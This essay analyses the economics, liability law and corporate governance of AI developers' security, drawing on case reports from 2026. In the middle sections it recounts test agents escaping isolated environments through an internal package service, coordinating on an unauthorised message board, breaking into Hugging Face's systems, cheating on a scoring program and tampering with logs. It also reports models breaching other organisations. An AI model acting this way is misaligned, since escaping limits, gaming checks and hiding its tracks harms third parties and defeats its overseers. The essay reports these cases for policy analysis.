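Company employees have described the problem too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer show that a company can still act alone, but pausing for two weeks is easier than pausing for the two years SL5 might take.

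### When one company's weakness exposes another

A company may also benefit less from its own protection if other companies are careless. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this problem in *Interdependent Security*, using airline baggage as an example. An airline can screen every bag its passengers check in and still load a bomb from another airline's flight. This happened in 1988, when a bomb in a suitcase checked in at Malta destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. The suitcase had passed through Frankfurt and London, and nobody had inspected it at either airport.

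The numerical example has two airlines. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20% chance of a $1,000 loss from its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a dangerous bag to the other airline. Screening costs $185 and removes the danger from the airline's own bags, but not from transferred ones. The table shows the expected cost to one airline, and screening costs $250 in the second row.

| Price of screening | Both screen | Only this airline screens | Only the other airline screens | Neither screens |
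|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185 | $185 | $285 | $200 | $280 |
| $250 | $250 | $350 | $200 | $280 |

If screening costs $185, each airline does best by doing whatever the other does. Screening is cheaper than not screening if the other airline screens ($185 against $200), but slightly more expensive if it doesn't ($285 against $280). Both may therefore go without, although each would save $95 if both screened. If screening costs $250, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma, because neither will screen whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both did.

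The two prices call for different solutions. At $185 the airlines only need assurance about each other, which an industry association might provide. At $250 assurance is not enough, and someone has to change the costs, for example by imposing a fine. Kunreuther and Heal accordingly list regulation, taxes and industry associations as solutions, and an industry association does not require a government.

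AI Lab Watch points out that an AI developer cannot easily prove to its rivals how secure it is, so each may suspect the others of cutting corners. An independent auditor could help with this even if it had no power to punish anyone.

Computer networks are more fragile than airlines because a virus can infect every machine it reaches, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the figures above, protecting a computer that has nine unprotected neighbours is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $77, compared with $200 if the neighbours were safe. The benefit of protecting one's own machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

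Frontier developers fall between these cases. They do not keep their weights on a common network, so a company that secures its own model gets most of the benefit. But Brundage notes that developers often run the same software, such as Kubernetes, which manages large groups of computers, and that employees take secrets with them when they change jobs. A state that steals a model from the least careful developer also reduces the lead of the careful ones.

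Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of an attack as fixed, although they acknowledge that terrorists may respond to security measures. However, a thief who wants any good model will probably choose the easiest one to steal, which gives every developer a reason to invest in enough security not to be the weakest. This does not give any of them a reason to be much more secure than the next, and the public can still suffer if the weakest developer's model is powerful enough.

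### What a company cannot see

Even a company that wanted to count every loss would need to know how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to estimate these figures. In the invented example, a developer trying only to protect itself would spend $40m instead of $61m if it thought an attack was half as likely as it really was. An attacker would then have a 10% chance of success instead of 7.1%.

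Companies know least about their most serious attackers. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies lack the tools, legal powers and resources that governments use against foreign spies. Intelligence agencies may learn that a state is preparing to target a developer before the developer sees any sign of it. The article recommends that agencies pass on such warnings quickly, in classified briefings where necessary.

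In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) cites unusual methods of attack described in a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. According to the report, hackers could work out the design of a small AI model from the electricity its hardware used, and could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Arnold objects that AI companies operate as ordinary commercial ventures while rival intelligence services treat them as strategic targets.

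A developer also sees little of the harm to other people. Its records may show which computers an escaped model entered, but only the owners know how much work they lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images made without consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of making the product. Such harm can be large in total even when no single victim has enough reason or evidence to contact the developer.

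But governments also lack information. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American officials do. Intelligence about attackers doesn't guarantee good defences either. Brundage points out that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office.

The information argument is therefore a good case for an exchange in which agencies warn companies about attackers and companies tell agencies what their models can do. Anthropic already does some of this with the American and British testing bodies. If an exchange gave a company most of the information it lacked, the company could keep making the decisions. The case for moving decisions elsewhere is stronger where a company cannot get the information, either because an agency would expose its sources by sharing it or because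 the harm is spread across people who report to no single company.

### Who gave the company permission

Suppose the developer in the example has excellent information and good intentions. It counts the full $10bn, spends $214m and leaves a 2.2% risk. It has done everything right by the standard of the Gordon–Loeb model, but the people who bear that risk have still not agreed to it.

The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so $1m saved by the developer fully offsets $1m lost by a hospital. The hospital might reject that exchange, or accept it only in return for compensation. It might also want to know why the company chose 2.2%, and have somewhere to complain. These are demands for a say in the decision, which the company does not meet by calculating more carefully.

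Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar admission. In a November 2025 television interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one." In another interview, reported by Fortune (2026), he said that power had concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Mythos had proved that AI models are tools "of global and national strategic consequence". That description makes it harder to treat protecting the models as a private business matter.

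Amodei's discomfort does not settle the question, and he may have other motives. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) replied that the regulation he asks for is conveniently the kind his company can afford. That is a good reason to scrutinize any rule a company proposes, but it does not give the company a mandate to decide alone. If Anthropic's advice on regulation is self-interested, its private decisions about risk may be too.

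The authority argument is that an institution the affected people can influence should set the limit on the risks an AI company imposes. A better objection to it is that people impose risks on one another all the time without asking, and no society could function if each person could veto every danger. But the argument does not require each person to consent to a company's security plan. Drivers do not need every pedestrian's consent either, and they still keep to speed limits that a legislature set and voters can change.

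Governments meet that standard only in part. A stolen model could harm people in any country, but an American regulator answers to American voters. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An elected government issued the order, but many of the people it shut out had no vote, and outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified it.

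So the argument supports public limits on risk, with reasons that people can examine and a way to contest them, but it does not show that the resulting decisions would be safer. Someone who cares only about preventing harm might prefer a skilled company to a clumsy regulator. Those who think people are entitled to a say in the dangers they face would object to the company deciding alone, even if its record were perfect.

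### When more security costs the public

The public does not always want more protection, even if companies provide too little, as the incentive argument suggests. Gordon and Loeb give the extreme case of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, whose contents nobody can steal or use.

Strong security at an AI company can have similar but milder effects. A developer may refuse access to university researchers who could have found a flaw, or limit a useful model to a few large customers. It may also tell a journalist that details of an accident are too sensitive to publish. Brundage wants much better protection for the most capable weights, but also writes that people benefit a great deal when developers release some models openly, and that not every system should be tightly secured. Just Security, however, stresses that a developer cannot withdraw weights it has made public.

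Suppose that, in the invented example, each $1m of added security also costs outsiders $1m because they lose access to the model or to information about it. The best spending for everyone then falls from $214m to about $148m, and the acceptable risk rises from 2.2% to 3.2%. If outsiders lost $9m for each $1m the company spent, the best figure would be $61m, exactly what the company would choose out of self-interest. If they lost more than that, the company would be spending too much on security. A company can ignore the costs of secrecy to outsiders just as it can ignore the costs of theft, so it may spend too much as well as too little.

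Secrecy may even benefit a company more than it improves security. A developer gains by hiding its methods from rivals, and it may also gain by hiding its failures from the public. A regulator would also have reason to demand too much secrecy if it were blamed for every theft but never for research that secrecy prevented.

Arnold takes this problem seriously but still wants the state to enforce secrecy for some models. He has written books on the harms of excessive government secrecy, yet he argues that openness alone cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service. He would sort models into tiers by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure, and medium-risk models would have public safety evaluations but secret weights. The government would classify the highest-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and it would vet staff.

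That top tier would make theft harder, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice a mistake. The METR and Redwood Research reviewers who found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring needed to see internal code and documents. Under Arnold's scheme, they might need a clearance first, and might then be unable to publish even a summary.

How much a developer's secrecy harms the public depends on what it keeps secret. Keeping model weights secret does little harm to most people, who never need the file. Withholding the results of safety tests, or the number of times a model has escaped, harms them more, because they need these facts to judge whether the company has taken too much risk. Some technical details would help an attacker and should stay private. But a developer can usually report, without explaining how to break in, that a test environment failed, whom the failure affected and whether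 an outsider has checked the repair.

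## Who pays when AI security fails

The argument from incentives depends on how much of the harm from a security failure the company itself bears. The failures of 2026 provide some evidence on this. In the best documented one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes what the company decided before and after the break-in.

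### The route OpenAI left open

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part in the break-in. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the break-in, was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release.

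The agents worked in isolated environments with no direct internet connection. But many research tasks need software packages, which OpenAI supplied through Artifactory, an internal service that could fetch material from outside. Many research tasks shared the same login. OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, given the threat as it understood it at the time. The agents later found flaws in the service that let them reach the internet.

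The choice of test made an escape more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for other ways to get a passing score. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from the unsolved group. OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the other agents.

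### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service, asking for files they could not reach. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to get onto the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. Investigators then found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. On 6 July OpenAI reported one of these flaws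 to JFrog, which makes the service.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

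OpenAI's decision to restart on 7 July shows how a developer can take a risk on other people's behalf. Waiting would have delayed the company's research, while an incomplete repair mostly endangered people outside it. The staff may well have thought the repair was good enough, and the warnings are easier to connect now than at the time. But no outsider who stood to lose from a mistake could ask for another week of checks.

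### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

The agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July, using flaws in its software and login credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

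Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it said it had informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events.

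On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its network, which seemed unrelated. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

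OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the agents first broke in. For most of that time it did not know there was anything to report, and it shared its suspicion the same day it arose. A stricter deadline for notifying victims would have helped Hugging Face very little, and much less than better monitoring or a decision to stop the tests in June.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a later review by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make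 the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive also saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. Hugging Face still had to repair its systems. If nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, a legal claim would probably depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care, and the warnings it missed in May, June and July would be important evidence.

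### Three more failures

The Australian government waited longer to hear from OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, at least ten days and perhaps almost six weeks later. A notification deadline could have made a difference here, because the government could not check what the models had seen or decide whether to warn anyone until it knew about the access.

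Anthropic had a similar containment failure. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

In the fourth case, according to press reports in April, unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. Such use is less serious than copying the model's weights, since the developer can still close the account, but it undermines the reason for withholding the model.

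| Case | Decision | Who was harmed or exposed | Delay before notice | Known cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | To resume hacking tests on 7 July after a partial repair | Hugging Face, some of its customers, and account holders at other services | Nine days after the agents broke in | Repairs, outside experts, halted research and a lawsuit by California |
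| OpenAI's models in the Medicare portal | To wait before telling the government | The Australian government, and possibly people with records in the system | More than ten weeks after access, including at least ten days after OpenAI knew | Part of the evidence in California's lawsuit; no Australian penalty known |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | To run hacking tests in environments with faulty configurations | The three organisations and the owners of 15 systems | At least three months from the earliest test to public disclosure | Suspended tests and training; no penalty known |
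| Users with unauthorised access to Mythos Preview | To give a contractor access | No victim publicly identified | Press reports appeared within weeks of the model's announcement | No penalty known |

### What the failures cost the developers

The Hugging Face break-in was expensive for OpenAI. The company rebuilt parts of its network, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and outside lawyers, stopped all work with the research prototype on 25 July, and then paused much of its training. These costs may exceed Hugging Face's losses, although neither company has published a total. The incident therefore gives little support to the claim that developers always escape the cost of a failure.

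But OpenAI chose the size of most of these costs itself, and none of them is known to have compensated Hugging Face. A long pause can make a company more careful while its victims still cover their own losses. Compensation without any wider consequence can repay victims without making the company more careful, because it may come to treat small payments as a normal expense.

Publicity also seems to have mattered. Hugging Face could discover the attack and describe it publicly before it knew who was responsible. The owner of a small website might never notice an intruder, and might not recognise an AI developer's agents if they did. In that case the developer would lose nothing unless it investigated its own models and published what it found.

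### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause would give them a financial reason to prevent it, but only up to the value of what they own. The economist Steven Shavell described this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Damage beyond that amount makes no difference to a company's finances, because the company cannot pay for it. A company that might cause more damage than it can pay for will therefore take too little care, and it may take on activities too dangerous to be worth doing.

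Suppose a company with $10bn in assets runs a test that has a 2% chance of causing $50bn in damage to other people. A better-isolated environment would cost $150m and cut the chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected damage by 1% of $50bn, or $500m, so the environment is well worth buying. But the company can lose only $10bn, so the environment would reduce its own expected loss by just 1% of $10bn, or $100m. That is less than the $150m cost, so the company will not buy it, even if the law makes the company liable for every dollar of damage. The purchase would make financial sense only if the company had more than $15bn in assets.

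That calculation uses strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count the better environment as reasonable care, a company that bought it would owe nothing. Without it, the company would expect to lose 2% of $10bn, or $200m, so it would spend the $150m. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can keep a company careful even when it could not pay for all the damage. But with these figures, a company worth less than $7.5bn would still take the risk.

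A negligence rule has two drawbacks. If a company takes reasonable care and a disaster happens anyway, the victims get nothing from it. Judges must also decide what reasonable care means for a kind of test that barely existed a few years ago, and they would probably rely on the practices of the same few developers.

The largest developers could probably pay for an incident like the one at Hugging Face many times over. California attracted $366bn in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. But developers spend much of the money they raise on computing, so it may be gone when victims seek compensation. Shavell's problem is most serious for small developers and for very large disasters, and such disasters are the main reason people worry about the security of frontier models.

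A company can also fail before a case reaches court. Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data* (2026) reports that California sued the genetic testing company in May 2026 over a breach that exposed nearly 7 million users' information. By then 23andMe had gone through bankruptcy and changed its name to Chrome Holding Co.

The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could get around the problem by adding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe. Suppose the poor environment in the example also has a 20% chance of causing a small breach, and the better one has a 10% chance. If courts added $4bn to the damages for each small breach, the better environment would save the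 company another $400m on top of the earlier $100m, for a total of $500m, which equals the public's gain.

It would be hard for a court to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. American constitutional law is also an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. If the small breach did $10m of harm, an extra $4bn would be 400 times that amount.

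### Proving harm from a stolen model

Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. Its logs recorded the attack, its investigation turned up an address belonging to OpenAI's package service, and OpenAI had preserved the agents' files. Even so, identifying the source required combining the companies' records.

The victim of an attack that used a stolen model would have a much harder time proving its case. Suppose a state steals a developer's weights, and a year later a criminal group uses a copy to attack a hospital. The hospital would have to show which model the attackers used, when they may have had several to choose from. It would also have to show that they got the model from this theft and could not have done the same damage with one anyone can download. And it would need details of the developer's security before the theft, most of which only the developer has. The developer could reply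 that the thief and the criminals caused the harm, and a court might agree.

If victims have trouble proving their case, companies have less incentive to take care, just as they do when their assets are limited. In the example, a careless company under a negligence rule expects to lose $200m. If victims could prove their case only half the time, it would expect to lose $100m and would no longer spend $150m on the better environment. The chance of proof may be far lower than half for theft of weights, so liability is likely to do more to prevent escape than theft. This partly offsets companies' own interests, which give them more reason to prevent theft than escape.

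### Insurance

Mandatory insurance could make up for a company's limited assets. An insurer covering the full $50bn in the example would have to charge at least $1bn for the 2% risk, and $500m once the company had the better environment. The company would save $500m in premiums by spending $150m on that environment. Even $20bn of mandatory cover would justify the purchase, because the premium would fall from $400m to $200m, but victims of the worst disaster would not receive full compensation.

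The company would not buy this insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost $500m even after the improvement, while the company stands to lose an average of only $200m without it, because other people bear any losses beyond its first $10bn. Shavell likewise argued that companies have less reason to insure against harm they might cause but could not pay for.

The scheme also works only if the insurer can check the company's security. If the insurer cannot tell a good environment from a bad one, it has to charge the same for both, and the company saves nothing by improving. In the Hugging Face case, an insurer would have needed to know about the shared login and the June alerts, which were internal until OpenAI described them.

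Such a policy would also be hard to price. Insurers set car insurance premiums using millions of past claims, but there are few past failures at AI companies, and each new model can do things the last one could not. Insurers can absorb many small, unrelated losses, but a single stolen model could produce thousands of claims at once, which could bankrupt the insurer and leave the public to bear the losses.

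### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, in a case that does not depend on Hugging Face claiming compensation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested. No court has ruled on these claims.

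One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers so many companies, public bodies and ordinary people online that its benefits to society cannot justify it. The Attorney General makes the argument from externalities in the complaint, objecting that users of connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

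The nuisance claim avoids some of the problems with ordinary liability because it lets the state ask a judge to stop a danger before it causes a disaster. At that point the company can still afford to act, and nobody has to trace a loss to a particular model. But the theory is fairly untested for AI. Florida had already used it in a suit over ChatGPT's effects on users, and The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls this an unusual legal approach. OpenAI could argue that testing a model's hacking ability benefits the public, since a developer needs to know what its model can do to choose suitable safeguards.

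California is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of improperly obtained money or property, and any profits from the alleged violations. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the money as damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties and equitable relief, which are different from compensation for hacked organisations' losses.

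The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the total would be $2.5bn per defendant. Profits from an internal test could be hard to calculate, because the test does not earn anything directly. An order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests might therefore cost the company more than the penalties.

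California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody outside the company. If both figures are right, the public could not judge more than 50 of the incidents, and any victims had less chance of learning what had happened.

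California and OpenAI also describe the discovery of the July attack differently. The state says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that its contact with Hugging Face the next day revealed the connection. If the case goes to trial, internal records from those days could settle this and the more important question of who knew about the earlier warnings.

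OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations, and NPR reports that Meta has said the same of its own models. Similar mistakes by other developers may suggest that the problem is hard to solve, but they do not show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

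OpenAI's argument about its openness is stronger. California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its reports on what went wrong. If a frank account of a failure mainly helps the people suing over it, other developers may publish less. A duty to report would reduce this problem, since a company could not protect itself by staying silent. The state disputes that OpenAI has been open, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

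Other states have shown interest. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a late-November newsletter, Bonta still described the California case as newly filed, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, and no later court filing had appeared in the news. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its models, but the order would not bind Anthropic, Meta or any other developer.

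## Whether company boards can speak for the public

An AI company's board of directors could order changes to model testing in an afternoon, while a court may take years to do so. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and oversee the managers who make the rest. If they gave enough weight to the interests of people outside the company, the public might not need another check on the company's security decisions.

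### What directors can do that outsiders cannot

Directors can see information that a company cannot safely publish. Publishing a list of unfixed security flaws would help attackers, but staff can show the list to directors, who have a legal duty to keep the company's secrets. Directors can also compare the security plan with the launch schedule and ask whether a deadline influenced the judgement that a model was safe.

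Boards also have authority over the people they question. A board can tell the chief executive to stop a test, while an auditor can only recommend stopping it and a regulator may first have to prove that the company broke a rule.

A board can also act faster than a government body. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests three days after its package service failed, and a day later its agents were back on the internet. No government body could have studied the repair in three days, but a board committee that knew about the earlier escapes could have asked for another week.

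Boards can also recruit specialists. Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The board is unlikely to have chosen him if it wanted a docile committee.

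These advantages help the public only if directors hear about a danger in time and are willing to put public safety ahead of profit. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, gives directors some encouragement to stay informed about dangers but much less to put safety first.

### The duty to oversee

Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed decision, even one that turns out badly. Most large companies' charters also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a stockholder seeking damages from them usually has to show disloyalty or bad faith.

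The *Caremark* decision of 1996 applied these ideas to oversight. A healthcare company had paid about $250m over illegal payments to doctors, and its stockholders sued the directors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006. Directors breach it if they never try to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The *Caremark* judge called a claim for such a breach possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

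*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is one of the few such cases to survive an early motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and ran short of cash. According to the complaint, which drew on the board's records, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. The directors replied that the company followed food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a company whose only product was ice cream, and let the case continue without deciding whether the directors were liable.

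The SolarWinds case of 2022 shows how little oversight can be enough to protect directors from liability. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network software, and up to 18,000 customers may have installed it. Pension funds that owned SolarWinds shares sued the directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge dismissed the claim. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one had received a briefing on it. Their failure to report to the full board may have been poor oversight, but the judge did not think it showed bad faith.

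The two cases also differed in the law involved. Blue Bell had to follow food safety rules, while the pension funds did not claim that SolarWinds' directors had knowingly let the company break a law. Delaware judges treat tolerating lawbreaking more severely than managing a business risk badly, so new AI laws could make directors' duties stricter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m when a developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A director who knew about such a violation and let it continue would be in a worse position than the SolarWinds directors.

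OpenAI's board looks more like SolarWinds' than Blue Bell's, because it has a safety committee. A stockholder suing over the Hugging Face break-in would probably have to show that directors knew about the warnings in May and June and ignored them, so the claim would probably fail if the warnings never reached them. A second failure of the same kind would make a stronger case, because directors can no longer say they didn't know after OpenAI published its technical report in August.

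Even a successful claim would do little for the victims. In both cases stockholders sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. The families of people who died from eating Blue Bell's ice cream could not use this duty to recover their own losses, and neither could SolarWinds' hacked customers. Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI's directors either.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

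Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm, OpenAI Group, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on strangers' safety if they can connect it to the company's long-term interest. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't need that connection. They may favour public goals even if this hurts sales or profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025).

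Anthropic's structure is meant to balance stockholders' financial interests, the public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to the prospectus quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A hospital that a stolen model could harm seems to fit the last description, but it cannot enforce this balancing, because under Delaware's statute directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out that the board decides how to weigh the interests. Its decision satisfies the statute if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that some person of sound judgement could approve.

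Only stockholders can sue over this balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2m worth if that is less. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2025 that OpenAI was valued at $500bn, which made 2% of it worth $10bn. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so $2m of its shares is now enough. A safety charity could in theory buy that many and sue, but it would still have to persuade a judge that the directors' choice was indefensible.

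In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, and stresses how much capital the industry needs. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a small counterexample, but it is weak evidence that the legal form matters, because an ordinary company's directors could have made the same decision to protect its reputation.

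### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025, when it planned to shift control to a for-profit company, ten former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. One of them, Page Hedley, feared that nobody would remain who could tell the company that a risky decision was "not OK", according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. OpenAI had at first intended to remove the nonprofit's oversight powers entirely, as Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reports. After nearly a year of talks with the two officials, it agreed in October 2025 to leave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The main terms on safety were:

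- The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them, although it owns only 26% of the business.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns.
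- The committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
- The offices of the two attorneys general monitor the company every quarter.

The rule about the mission goes further than ordinary public benefit law because it requires directors to disregard investors' financial interests. In the invented example of weight theft, directors who followed the rule would have no financial reason to stop spending at the $61m that best serves the company. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that faster progress serves that mission better than stronger security.

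The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and many of them also sit on the board of the business. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Ellen Aprill, who thinks the terms are stronger than earlier proposals but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, while Christiano attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

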